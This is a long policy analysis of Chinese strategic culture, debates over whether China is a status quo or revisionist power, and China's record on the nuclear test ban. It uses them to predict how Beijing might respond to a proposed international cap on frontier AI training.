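Huiyun Feng's *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007) examines modern leaders instead of ancient texts. It uses the Verbs in Context method, which scores the verbs in a leader's statements on a scale from punishing and threatening to promising and rewarding. The verbs a leader uses about other states indicate how hostile he thinks the world is, and those he uses about his own state indicate how cooperative he thinks it should be. Feng used the results to test rival views of China, and studied the Korean War, the 1962 war with India and the 1979 war with Vietnam. She concluded that China had followed a defensive strategic culture.

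The method's weakness is that it relies on what leaders choose to say. If Chinese leaders always describe their wars as defensive, counting their verbs will indicate a defensive outlook whether or not that outlook restrains them.

Andrew Scobell thinks Chinese strategic culture does not favour negotiated limits. In *China and Strategic Culture* (2002), he accepts that most Chinese leaders and strategists sincerely believe their tradition is peaceful. But he argues that they also believe that any war China fights is just, that threats surround the country, and that "active defence" can include striking first. He calls this combination of beliefs a "Cult of Defense" and says it allows leaders to justify almost any use of force to themselves. Beijing officially called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack", and Scobell cites a prominent military scholar who insisted that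 all eight of China's military actions since 1949 had been self-defence.

Scobell's account fits the evidence better than either Johnston's or Feng's alone, because it explains how peaceful language and offensive operations can come from the same people. On his account, Chinese officials could sincerely call their AI programme peaceful and still see no reason to limit it. Even Feng's more reassuring conclusion would not show that China would accept limits, since a purely defensive government may want the best models so that nobody can attack it with better ones.

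Yuan-kang Wang gives ideas much less weight. In *Harmony and War* (2011), he examines the Song and Ming dynasties, which historians regard as especially Confucian, and argues that the balance of power drove their security policy while Confucianism supplied justification or cover. The Song accepted negotiated restraint in 1005, when it agreed to pay silver and silk every year to the Liao empire in the north, and both sides promised not to build new fortifications along the border. The peace lasted for more than a century. Confucian officials could call the agreement benevolent, but the Song made it only after failing to recover territory from the Liao by war. Wang's theory explains only broad patterns, however. A weak state can buy peace, find allies, arm itself or wait, and the balance of power does not determine which it will choose.

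### The fear of falling behind

The modern Chinese belief that "the backward get beaten" (*luohou jiu yao aida*) matters more for AI than anything in Sunzi. The saying is familiar in Chinese politics, and Stalin used almost the same words in a 1931 speech on industrialisation. In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, Li Bin (2015), a physicist who joined China's delegation to the nuclear test ban talks in 1996, traces the fear behind it to the First Opium War, when Britain defeated a China that had fallen behind in military technology. He says that American analysts look for an enemy with the ability and intention to do harm, while Chinese analysts look for dangerous situations, including "technical lagging". On this view, a gap in technology invites attack even if nobody has yet turned the technology into a weapon.

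Li's introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016) describes two Chinese responses to new military technology. The first was to the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. When Chinese policymakers heard about it, they feared a new generation of weapons they did not understand. Chinese scientists mastered the technology, but the government decided not to manufacture or deploy the bomb because it conflicted with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The second was to the American missile defence programme of 1983, known as Star Wars. Chinese scholars worried less about the planned system than about the discoveries the research might produce, a danger Li calls a "science surprise". China responded in 1986 with the 863 Plan, a national programme to catch up in high technology.

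In both cases, China wanted the knowledge whether or not it wanted the weapon. That habit is compatible with a ban on deployment, and it helps explain why China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in 2018 but not on developing them. The habit is much harder to reconcile with a cap on frontier AI. Scientists can study a neutron bomb without building one, but a company learns what a larger model can do mainly by training it. A treaty that banned large training runs would therefore prohibit what Li says China does to feel safe. China could accept the treaty more easily if it also stopped the United States from making discoveries that China could not follow, because the cap would then protect China from a science surprise.

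Li also describes two differences that could mislead American negotiators. Chinese experts use "arms race" to mean a contest for global dominance, so China could promise not to join one and still build more weapons in response to another country's. A promise not to join an AI race could leave the same room for AI development. He also says that economic arguments often outweigh security ones in Chinese policy debates, which would be unusual in Washington. Xi has given security more weight since Li wrote, but supporters of an AI limit would still have to overcome the case for economic growth.

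### Secrecy and the weaker side

Chinese officials have traditionally held that a country should be open about its intentions before its capabilities. This view reflects a practical calculation about weakness, since a stronger enemy may be able to destroy a small nuclear force in one attack if it knows where the weapons are. The stronger state risks much less by publishing the same information, so a rule requiring equal openness from both can leave the weaker one worse off.

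Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a distinct Chinese tradition of arms control, shaped by China's position as the weaker party. It aims to protect military modernisation, puts building capability before reassuring others and keeps a high level of secrecy. Wu Riqiang, a Tsinghua University professor and former missile designer, explains the history in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). American nuclear threats during the Korean War led China to decide in 1955 that it needed the bomb, and the nuclear powers then tried to stop it from testing one. Chinese leaders concluded that the superpowers write the rules after finishing their own experiments. Beijing called the first test ban a "big fraud" in 1963 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*).

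The AI proposals resemble that history closely enough to make agreement harder. American companies would be asking for a limit after training the largest models, and inspectors would want to know where China keeps its chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let members bomb data centres as a last resort, so China might see a full declaration of its data centres as a list of targets.

According to the University of Technology Sydney (2025), Tong Zhao, Li's co-editor and a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing promotes no-first-use pledges to get its nuclear peers, above all the United States, to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. This means that neither side can disarm the other and escape retaliation. AI could upset that condition if a much better model let one country find the other's submarines or disable its command systems. A limit that prevented this would serve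 an aim China already has. American negotiators would probably get further with that argument than with warnings about extinction, although they would have to admit that the United States is vulnerable too.

Chinese secrecy also harms China. *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that Beijing's refusal to hold serious talks or be open leaves Americans disillusioned with cooperation and encourages them to expand their own nuclear and missile defence forces. That expansion then confirms Beijing's belief that it needs more weapons.

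### Is arms control a "struggle"?

A harsher account of Chinese thinking circulates in Washington. Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the May 2026 summit, he wrote that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He added that they blame Soviet arms control concessions for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that held this view would see any AI limit as a trap.

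The first half is plausible and matches Wu's account of how China experienced the test bans. But "struggle" is a standard Party word for any contested business, including diplomacy and fighting corruption, so its use in a military text would not show that the writer rejects agreements. The Chinese government also presents arms control as something it should help to lead. According to Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the government's November 2025 white paper has a new chapter on governing emerging fields that covers AI and technology controls. Beijing could use that framing to bring American chip export controls into any negotiation on AI. The tone towards Washington is still hostile. In the text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, Beijing accuses an unnamed "certain country" of keeping a massive nuclear stockpile and undermining the security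 of others.

The claim about Soviet concessions has much weaker support. McGuire names no text that makes it, and in the best-documented PLA explanation of the Soviet collapse, the Soviet mistake was to join an arms race. Li Jijun, a general and former deputy head of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that Star Wars was mainly a ruse. As Scobell summarises him, Washington never intended to deliver the system, but the Soviets were frightened into raising their military spending, which contributed to the collapse. A Chinese leader who accepted this account would have reason to avoid an expensive AI race, and also to suspect that American talk about AI, whether boastful or alarmed, is meant to mislead.

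Civilian experts have drawn other lessons from the same history. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu treats the American–Soviet negotiations as experience China can learn from, and stresses the value of regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation. Wu does not speak for the PLA, but his article is evidence that Chinese strategists do not all share one view of the Soviet case.

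### What culture can explain

Culture cannot explain when China accepts limits. China denounced the test ban in 1963, yet by 1996 it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed a much broader test ban, though the memory of the Opium War was the same in both years. Li himself attributes much of China's changing attitude to non-proliferation to the economic reforms that began in 1978 and to a later rebalancing of economic and security interests. According to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), American policies under George W. Bush and Barack Obama also influenced Chinese attitudes.

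Defenders of the cultural approach can reply that culture changes. Stevens says that an external shock can make elites rethink their assumptions, and points to the 1973 Arab-Israeli War and the 1991 Gulf War, which led China to rewrite its military strategy. This is reasonable up to a point, but if scholars infer a cultural change from every policy change, no evidence could disprove the theory.

Johnston has also become more cautious. In his lecture *Caveat Emptor* (2023), he warned against assuming that culture explains an outcome without testing other causes. He also criticised the American habit of treating Chinese people as natural masters of long-term deception. The lecture lists elements of at least three strategic cultures in China. People in the first group see conflict everywhere. Those in the second follow ordinary power politics, recognising some shared interests and using both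 force and institutions to defend sovereignty. Those in the third expect trade and multilateral institutions to keep conflict under control. An AI limit might appeal to the second and third groups, so much depends on which group the leadership listens to.

Culture can help predict how Beijing will react to particular terms and arguments. A proposal that treats China as a culprit is likely to fail, even if its technical content is fair. Ford (2016), writing for the National Bureau of Asian Research, argues that the Party has inherited a moralism that leads it to stress its own virtue and its opponents' wickedness, which makes compromise harder to justify. Public shaming encourages this moralism. In June 2020 an American envoy posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags at nuclear talks in Vienna that China had refused to attend. Wu notes that the attempt to shame China into negotiating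 failed, and thinks that pressure only confirms the belief that arms control is a political weapon.

McGuire, by contrast, would tighten export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because he thinks a frightened China would then want to negotiate limits on American models. The history of the 863 Plan suggests that China would instead spend more on catching up, as it did when the gap widened before. McGuire could answer that such a crash programme might fail, because catching up is harder in advanced chips than in most technologies. Even then, China would be negotiating from the technological weakness its leaders have spent decades trying to escape, and it would have a strong reason to leave the agreement once it could.

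### Predictions for an AI limit

Johnston, Feng, Scobell and Wang wrote about war, and Li and Wu about nuclear weapons, so any predictions about AI drawn from their work are extrapolations.

| Account | A cap that preserves the American lead | An equal cap on both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston: parabellum | Refuse, or sign and keep catching up | Sign while weaker, leave when stronger |
| Feng: defensive leaders | Refuse, because it leaves China exposed | Accept if the United States is visibly bound |
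| Scobell: Cult of Defense | Refuse, and call the refusal self-defence | Accept in principle, but seek exceptions for "defensive" work |
| Wang: balance of power | Accept only under overwhelming pressure | Accept if China expects to lose an open race |
| Li and Wu: the weaker party | Refuse | Accept limits on use before limits on research, with little openness |

The September 2026 replies to Amodei don't show which of these accounts is right, because nearly all the accounts predict that China would reject a slowdown designed to keep it behind. They differ more over what happens as China catches up. Johnston and Wang would expect its interest in a cap to fall, since it would have less to gain from restraining the leader. Wu expects a more secure China to become more willing to cooperate on reducing risks. The nuclear record gives him little support. Wu's own figures show China's stockpile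 growing from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and Beijing still avoided serious talks. But the American arsenal remains several times larger, and Wu says Chinese strategists still doubt that their forces would survive a first strike.

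## Is China a status quo or a revisionist power, and what would that predict?

Whether China would keep an AI limit after catching up depends partly on what it wants its power for. Scholars of international relations usually ask whether a state is a status quo power, broadly content with the existing rules and the distribution of power among states, or a revisionist power that wants to change them. The first Trump administration called China revisionist in its 2017 National Security Strategy, and many American politicians in both parties now agree, but academics are much more divided.

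### Johnston's indicators

Johnston (2003), in *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, tried to make the labels "status quo" and "revisionist" measurable. He asked whether China joined international institutions, followed their rules, tried to change those rules from inside, and sought to shift the distribution of power.

He found that China had gone from near isolation in the 1960s to belonging to more international organisations than its level of development would predict. It followed some international rules more closely than others. It defended sovereignty firmly and was moving towards the prevailing rules on trade and arms control, but it was out of step on human rights. He saw little sign that China tried to rewrite the rules of bodies such as the World Bank after joining them. Chinese leaders often said they wanted a "multipolar" world, but he did not find them building the alliances or armed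 forces of a state determined to end American dominance. Taiwan was the main exception, because China was arming to stop it from becoming formally independent.

The last of these findings is now the most outdated. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships and a fast-growing nuclear arsenal. It has also founded its own institutions, which are hard to classify as status quo or revisionist. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in 2013, looks like a rival to the World Bank but has financed projects with it.

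Johnston later rejected the choice between the two labels. *China in a World of Orders* (Johnston, 2019) argues that there is no single American-led order for China to accept or reject. States have built separate orders for separate subjects, and China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. According to a companion article, *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (Johnston, 2019), China strongly supports the order based on sovereignty and the United Nations. It opposes the order that protects people's political rights against their own governments, and it invokes sovereignty to call criticism of its human rights record interference. Johnston rates China as moderately supportive on trade, because its tariffs had fallen a long way since the 1990s but theft of technology and hidden barriers persisted.

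Johnston also thought it hard to argue that China's support for the arms control regimes it had joined was weaker in 2019 than in 1997. But he called China an obvious outlier on the law of the sea.

### The case that China is revisionist

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, makes the most detailed case that China is a revisionist power in *The Long Game* (2021). He collected Party documents, leaders' speeches and officials' memoirs, gave more weight to the more authoritative ones, and checked them against what China did. He argues that since the end of the Cold War China has followed a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally, and has adjusted it whenever its leaders changed their estimate of American power.

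Doshi's best evidence concerns Deng Xiaoping's guideline that China should hide its capabilities and bide its time. He cites texts in which later leaders tied the guideline to the international balance of power, which implies that it would lapse as China grew stronger. In 2009, after the financial crisis had damaged the United States, Hu Jintao told Chinese diplomats that the country should "actively accomplish something". From 2017, after Britain had voted to leave the European Union and Americans had elected Trump, Party texts described "great changes unseen in a century".

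Doshi's account also undermines Johnston's first indicator. He argues that China joined regional bodies such as APEC in the 1990s partly to stop Washington from using them against it, and then worked to keep them weak. If he is right, a high rate of joining doesn't show that China is content, and a hostile China might sign an AI agreement because a treaty that bound the United States would be an easy way to hold back a stronger rival.

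Some of his texts can be read more innocently, because a country that wants only to be left alone also has reason to keep quiet while it is weak and speak up later. Scobell and He (2026) write in the *Washington Quarterly* that Beijing has no comprehensive plan for world domination, and that its leaders act from an instinctive fear that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist Party rule. Jonah Reisboard and Peter Mattis take the opposite view in Statecraft & Strategy's *The CCP's Pursuit of Global Power* (2026). They trace the Party's global ambitions back to Mao, who quarrelled with Stalin over which country should lead the international communist movement.

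John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago expects a strong China to try to dominate Asia as the United States dominated the Americas, whoever governs it. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Great powers can hurt each other and can never be sure of each other's intentions, so the safest course for each is to dominate its own region and keep any other state from dominating a different one. His prediction therefore doesn't depend on evidence about what Chinese leaders think.

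His argument is hard to refute with speeches or UN votes, but it leaves out geography. The United States rose with two weak neighbours and two oceans, while China has India, Japan and Russia close by, and a bid for dominance could unite some of them against it. The theory also treats Washington and Beijing alike. It predicts that the United States would refuse any cap that gave up its lead, and that both governments would keep a treaty only while it suited them.

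### The South China Sea

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 but later rejected a ruling under it on the South China Sea. The convention gives coastal states rights to the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of their shores. But China also claims historic rights inside the "nine-dash line", a boundary on its maps that takes in most of the sea and extends far into the 200-mile zones of the Philippines, Vietnam and others.

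The Philippines began an arbitration case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in January 2013, and China refused to take part. On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every point. They found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources inside its nine-dash line. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights and severely damaged coral reefs by building artificial islands. The convention makes the ruling final and binding, but Beijing declared it null and void.

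Beijing argued that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction. In 2006 it had used an opt-out in the Law of the Sea convention to exclude disputes over maritime boundaries from compulsory arbitration, and it said the Philippine case was really about boundaries and sovereignty. The arbitrators rejected this objection, and the convention gives them the power to decide whether they have jurisdiction. China's defenders can also point out that the United States ignored the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling against it over Nicaragua and has never ratified the Law of the Sea convention. Great powers may tend to defy international courts whether or not they are revisionist.

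Some scholars have argued that China quietly adjusted to the ruling. For example, Filipino fishermen returned for a time to a reef that Chinese ships had closed to them. David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, approvingly cited a claim that China "has been cooperating surprisingly well" with the ruling. In *The Authors Respond*, Schake (2020) answered that no government with a claim in the South China Sea would agree. Later events support Schake. Chinese coastguard ships repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine supply boats in 2023 and 2024.

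Standing beside President Obama in September 2015, Xi also gave his personal assurance that China did not intend to pursue militarisation of the Spratlys, the island group where it was building. By 2018, according to American officials, China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the islands. Beijing called such deployments necessary defence facilities and denied that they amounted to militarisation. Neither government had defined the word. The "minimum guardrails" for AI from the Shenzhen meeting are also undefined.

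The arbitration suggests that China would resist any clause in an AI treaty that let outsiders rule on its compliance. Scher and colleagues' draft partly avoids this problem by giving China a veto, but the veto would also let China block a finding that it had cheated.

### Replies to the revisionist case

One reply is to hold the United States to the same standard. *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations* (Chan, Hu and He, 2019) compares the two countries' policy statements, participation in international institutions and agreements, and votes at the United Nations. It concludes that a rising power is not always revisionist and a dominant one does not always defend the existing order. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, takes the result to show that the United States has "some very revisionist coloring", at least compared with China. Trump has since withdrawn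 the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

UN votes are weak evidence, however, because developing countries hold most of the seats in the General Assembly and China gives up little by voting with them. The comparison is more useful for understanding how Beijing may see Washington. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the next president would keep an American commitment to an AI cap.

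In *Contesting Revisionism*, Chan, Feng and colleagues (2021) distinguish "hard" revisionism, through war and conquest, from "soft" revisionism, through changing institutions. They think the soft kind is more likely today. China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai would count as soft revisionism at most, and even that is doubtful because no established world body for AI exists.

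*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) is the most ambitious recent defence of the status quo view. Kang, Wong and Chan ran a computer-assisted analysis of 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, drawing mainly on the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and Qiushi, its policy magazine. They tracked the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China is a status quo power concerned mainly with its own stability, and that its aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". Almost all of Beijing's major concerns, including Taiwan and Tibet, date back at least to the nineteenth century. Many theorists expect a state's ambitions to grow with its power, but they say China's list of claims has not become much longer as the country got richer.

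Critics objected first to the evidence. In one of four letters the journal published, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2026, *Correspondence*) wrote that the data show "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that even insincere statements, repeated to schoolchildren, show what the government wants its people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter commentary on the article, adds that such a message constrains leaders because they suffer politically if they visibly contradict it. But the Party also controls how contradictions are explained to the public, as it did for the invasion of Vietnam, so this constraint may be weaker in China than in a country with a free press.

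Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, in the same set of letters (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2026), point out that counting phrases also has a technical weakness, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms that a search for the country's name will miss. China's 2025 white paper on arms control, for example, refers to a "certain country". Doshi also replied, accusing Kang and colleagues of picking evidence in a way that made it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence, according to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, by Minran Liu of the University of Queensland.

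The objection based on China's conduct is more serious. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu accepts in Asia Times that most of China's territorial claims are old, but argues that they were already vast and that a stronger China now enforces them harder. His examples include military bases on artificial islands, building near the Indian border, regular incursions around the Japanese-held Senkaku Islands and growing pressure on Taiwan. The letters make a similar point, that China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have not changed.

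Liu argues that if critics treat military growth, anger at American deployments and fear of containment all as proof of ambition, then nothing China does could count against their view. He asks what evidence would change their minds. An AI treaty might provide some. A government that wanted to overtake the United States would hurt its own chances by opening its data centres and stopping large training runs, so if China did both, that would be much better evidence of its aims than any speech.

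The evidence on whether China is a revisionist power is mixed. China wants more control over its own region and less American power near its coast, and it uses coercion to get them. The evidence that it wants to replace the United States as world leader is weaker. Kuo (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, quotes Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who told the South China Morning Post that his country had neither a strong appetite nor the capability to fill the gap left by Trump. But Tsang (2026), in *What the West fails to grasp about China's strategy to lead the world*, thinks that Xi does seek leadership, by winning over developing countries and taking Taiwan.

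### Why the label does not settle the AI question

A status quo power defends existing rules, but frontier AI has almost no international rules to defend. The closest thing to an established order is American export controls on chips, which Beijing rejects. A freeze on training would be a new and very intrusive rule, and it would roughly fix the present distribution of AI power, with American companies ahead. A status quo power could therefore refuse a freeze, and a revisionist power could welcome one if it stopped the Americans from getting further ahead.

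A finer classification helps a little. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Sino-US Competition and the Importance of Disaggregating China's Revisionism* describes one that separates satisfaction with the rules from satisfaction with the distribution of power. A status quo power accepts both, and a revolutionary power accepts neither. A "reformist" power accepts the distribution of power but wants different rules, while a "positionalist" power accepts the rules but wants a higher place. A positionalist power would be harder to bring into an AI freeze than a reformist one, even though it might have an excellent record in existing institutions.

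It is also unclear what the status quo in AI would be. If China's leaders expect to close the seven-month gap with the United States, they have something to lose from a freeze, even if they would never break a rule to gain an advantage. If they expect AI to start improving itself in American laboratories first, freezing the gap could look much safer to them than leaving it open to a sudden increase.

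Johnston's separate orders suggest that China's response to an AI limit would depend largely on which order the limit belonged to. China would be more likely to accept a limit it saw as arms control, where Johnston found it fairly cooperative, than one it saw as an extension of the export controls, which it is fighting. The limit would also stand a better chance if it used the language China uses about AI at the United Nations, with explicit respect for sovereignty, than if it were presented as a rescue of American policy, although no wording would make inspections welcome.

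The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues in APARC's *Problems with Revisionism* that China wants to change the outcomes that international institutions produce, not how they work. This suggests that after joining an AI treaty, Beijing would take its seat on the treaty's council, follow the procedures, and use them to loosen the limits that hurt it most, such as those on research into better chips.

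### The four combinations

Combining the two labels with a country's position in AI gives four cases. The predictions come from the definitions and the arguments above, because nobody has yet tested them on AI.

| | Behind in AI | Ahead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo power | Refuses a cap that leaves it exposed. Accepts one that visibly restrains the leader, and keeps it | Accepts most readily, because a cap protects a position it likes |
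| Revisionist power | Accepts if it expects to fall further behind. Prepares to catch up, and leaves when it can | Refuses while its lead is growing, or offers a freeze that makes the lead permanent |

China is in the left-hand column, where both status quo and revisionist states might sign, for different reasons. A status quo China would sign to make itself safer. Scobell and He's account fits this version of China and shows why even it would be hard to satisfy. A government that believes Washington wants to end its rule would probably ask for something to offset the American lead, such as access to chips or to American companies' safety research.

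If a revisionist China accepted limits on frontier AI, it would be doing so to gain time. Japan between the world wars is a close parallel. Lorenzo Termine and Gabriele Natalizia (*China may be challenging the US-led international order*) compare the two countries and call China an "incremental" revisionist, one that pursues its goals by moderate means. In 1922 Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. Its navy minister accepted the lower figure because he knew Japan could not outbuild American industry. In December 1934, under leaders who wanted an empire in Asia, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

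That treaty held down the number of battleships for well over a decade, though many people would call it a failure. A limit that China intended to abandon eventually might still be worth having if researchers could use a delay of that length, about what Plan A aims for, to learn how to control superintelligence. The danger is that a state can leave an AI treaty much faster than it can build a battleship, even with the twelve months' notice that Scher and colleagues propose.

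Whether China is a status quo or a revisionist power would matter most if it caught up or moved ahead in AI. A status quo China would then be the easiest partner to keep in an agreement, and a revisionist China the hardest. American negotiators could not easily tell in advance which they were facing. A China that planned to leave would want short notice periods, light inspections and freedom to continue research, but the weaker party Wu describes, which fears attack and hides what it has, would also ask for light inspections.

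## What has China done about nuclear testing?

China has accepted at least one arms control limit that left it far behind the United States. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States. Most theories of Chinese strategic culture predict that Beijing would refuse a deal like that. But China has never ratified the treaty, and the US government now says that China tested in secret in 2020.

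### From denunciation to restraint, 1963–1986

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. By then the nuclear powers had carried out almost 500 tests, while China had carried out none. Testing underground is hard for a beginner, and China did not manage it until 1969. Joining the treaty would therefore have stopped China's programme while the superpowers continued theirs. Beijing called the treaty a fraud and instead proposed a world conference on destroying all nuclear weapons.

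China had good reason to be suspicious. In June 1959 the Soviet Union went back on a promise to give China a sample bomb, saying the transfer could upset its test ban talks with the West. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help limit or prevent a Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev was not interested. China also had no say in most of the relevant institutions. Its scientists did not attend the big Geneva conferences on peaceful nuclear energy in 1955 and 1958, and it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency only in 1984, according to a history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

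China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert. On 16 October 1980 it carried out the last atmospheric test by any country. In March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang promised that China would not test in the atmosphere again. China has kept that promise, but it did not join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It could already test underground by 1986, so the promise did little to restrict its testing.

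### Testing during the talks

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994. The United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing. China tested six more times before the talks ended. One test came on 15 May 1995, four days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise of a test ban by 1996. France resumed testing later that year, and UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, treats the two countries' tests together as the aftermath of the extension. Japan responded to the Chinese tests by freezing most of its grant aid to China, but not its much larger loans.

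In 1986 the weapon designers Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min warned China's leaders that the United States and the Soviet Union had learned nearly all they could from nuclear testing and might soon agree to stop, which would leave China's own programme unfinished. They recommended testing faster. After a test on 8 June 1996, China announced that it would carry out one more. It carried out that test on 29 July, the day negotiators returned to Geneva for their final session on the test ban, and began a moratorium the next day.

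India blocked the finished test ban treaty in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. China signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature, and the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) notes that it was the second country to do so.

China kept testing until it had finished its planned series, and then stopped. If Beijing expected a cap on AI training to take effect in two years, it would have a similar reason to approve its largest training runs before the deadline.

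### What China won and lost in the bargaining

The treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, which pick up shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. If the network detects something suspicious, members can ask the suspected country to explain it or request an inspection on its territory. A 51-member Executive Council decides whether the inspection goes ahead. China cared most about how these inspections would work and which countries would have to join the treaty.

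| Issue | What China wanted | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Permission | A ban, which members can reconsider after ten years |
| Votes needed for an inspection | Two-thirds of the council (34) | 30 |
| Evidence for requesting an inspection | Data from the shared network only | Network data, or a country's own technical intelligence |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | A commitment in the text | Nothing |
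| Entry into force | Ratification by every country able to test | Ratification by 44 named countries |

Peaceful explosions are nuclear blasts for civilian purposes such as digging canals. China argued that a developing country should not give up a technology that might prove useful. The other negotiators objected that any such blast could also teach a government about weapons. On 6 June 1996, two days before its second-to-last test, China accepted a ban on condition that members could reconsider it later. The treaty lets them do so at a review conference ten years after entry into force, but any change would need consensus, so a single member could block it. China won almost nothing on this point, though it may not have lost much, since it had no known programme of civilian explosions.

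China feared that hostile governments would use false alarms to justify inspections of its military sites. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a paper published by Stanford University and sympathetic to the Chinese side, identifies inspections as one of two issues on which the delegation held out late in the talks. Western governments wanted inspections to be easy to start. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26 votes. China wanted 34, and after talks with the United States it settled for 30, which meant that 22 members could block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. China also secured the right to shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection.

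The compromise figure understates what China accepted, because China has no veto on that council. If 30 other governments voted to inspect Lop Nur, China would have a legal duty to let inspectors into an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres within days. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would require less of China here, since Beijing could veto any decision of the treaty's governing council.

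China lost most of the argument over whether a country could use its own intelligence to request an inspection. The United States had far better satellites and sensors than anyone else, and China did not want American intelligence to trigger inspections. China proposed adding satellites to the shared network so that every member would have the same information, but other countries thought that too expensive. The treaty lets a country use its own technical data if it collected the data in line with international law. China did get human spying excluded, and when it signed, it declared that it firmly opposed the use of espionage to abuse verification rights.

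China also failed to get a promise of no first use. CAPSS reports that China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, listed this among the disappointments with the final text.

China also held out over membership. It insisted, along with Russia and Britain, that the treaty should not take effect until every country able to test had joined. The final list of required members has 44 countries with nuclear reactors, including India, Pakistan and Israel. India had already said it would not sign. China therefore agreed to intrusive inspections under a treaty that was unlikely to enter into force soon. Thirty years later the inspections still do not apply, so China has never had to accept one.

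### What the ban froze

When China stopped testing, it had conducted less than a twentieth as many nuclear tests as the United States. The count exaggerates the gap in knowledge, because the United States used many of its tests to check old designs or to see how equipment survived a blast. China also learned quickly from a few tests, and exploded a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first device. Even so, after testing ended, the American laboratories had far more data than China's for checking their computer models.

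That difference still matters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* makes the point in its title. Specialists warned in Losey (2025), *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. On this view, the ban protects an American lead, much as an early cap on AI training would.

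The ban did not restrict how many weapons China could build. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2015 without any test that Beijing has acknowledged. China can keep producing warhead designs it tested before 1996, but deploying a very different, untested design would be risky.

### Why did China sign?

Johnston gives the best-known explanation in *Social States* (2008), which asks why governments sometimes cooperate when doing so does not serve their material power. He studies China's part in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and looks for three social processes. A newcomer may copy other members, its officials may be persuaded to believe in a rule, or its government may follow a rule it dislikes to win the group's approval and avoid its disapproval. Johnston calls the third process social influence and places the test ban in this category. On his account, many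 Chinese specialists saw the treaty as a real sacrifice that would hold China's weapons at a lower technical level, but the leadership did not want China to be the major power that wrecked a popular treaty.

If he is right, Beijing would sometimes accept a limit on its power for the sake of its reputation. That would encourage supporters of an AI treaty, but only if the treaty had very wide support. In 1996, 158 countries voted for the test ban in the General Assembly and three voted against. No proposal to limit frontier AI has anything like that backing.

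The simplest alternative explanation for China's signing is that it had finished the tests it needed. The 1986 letter and the June 1996 announcement of one last test both support this. The DF-31, a road-mobile long-range missile that entered service about ten years later, is further evidence, because China's last tests probably served to develop a smaller warhead for it. If China had met its main military goal, it could get credit for signing while giving up little.

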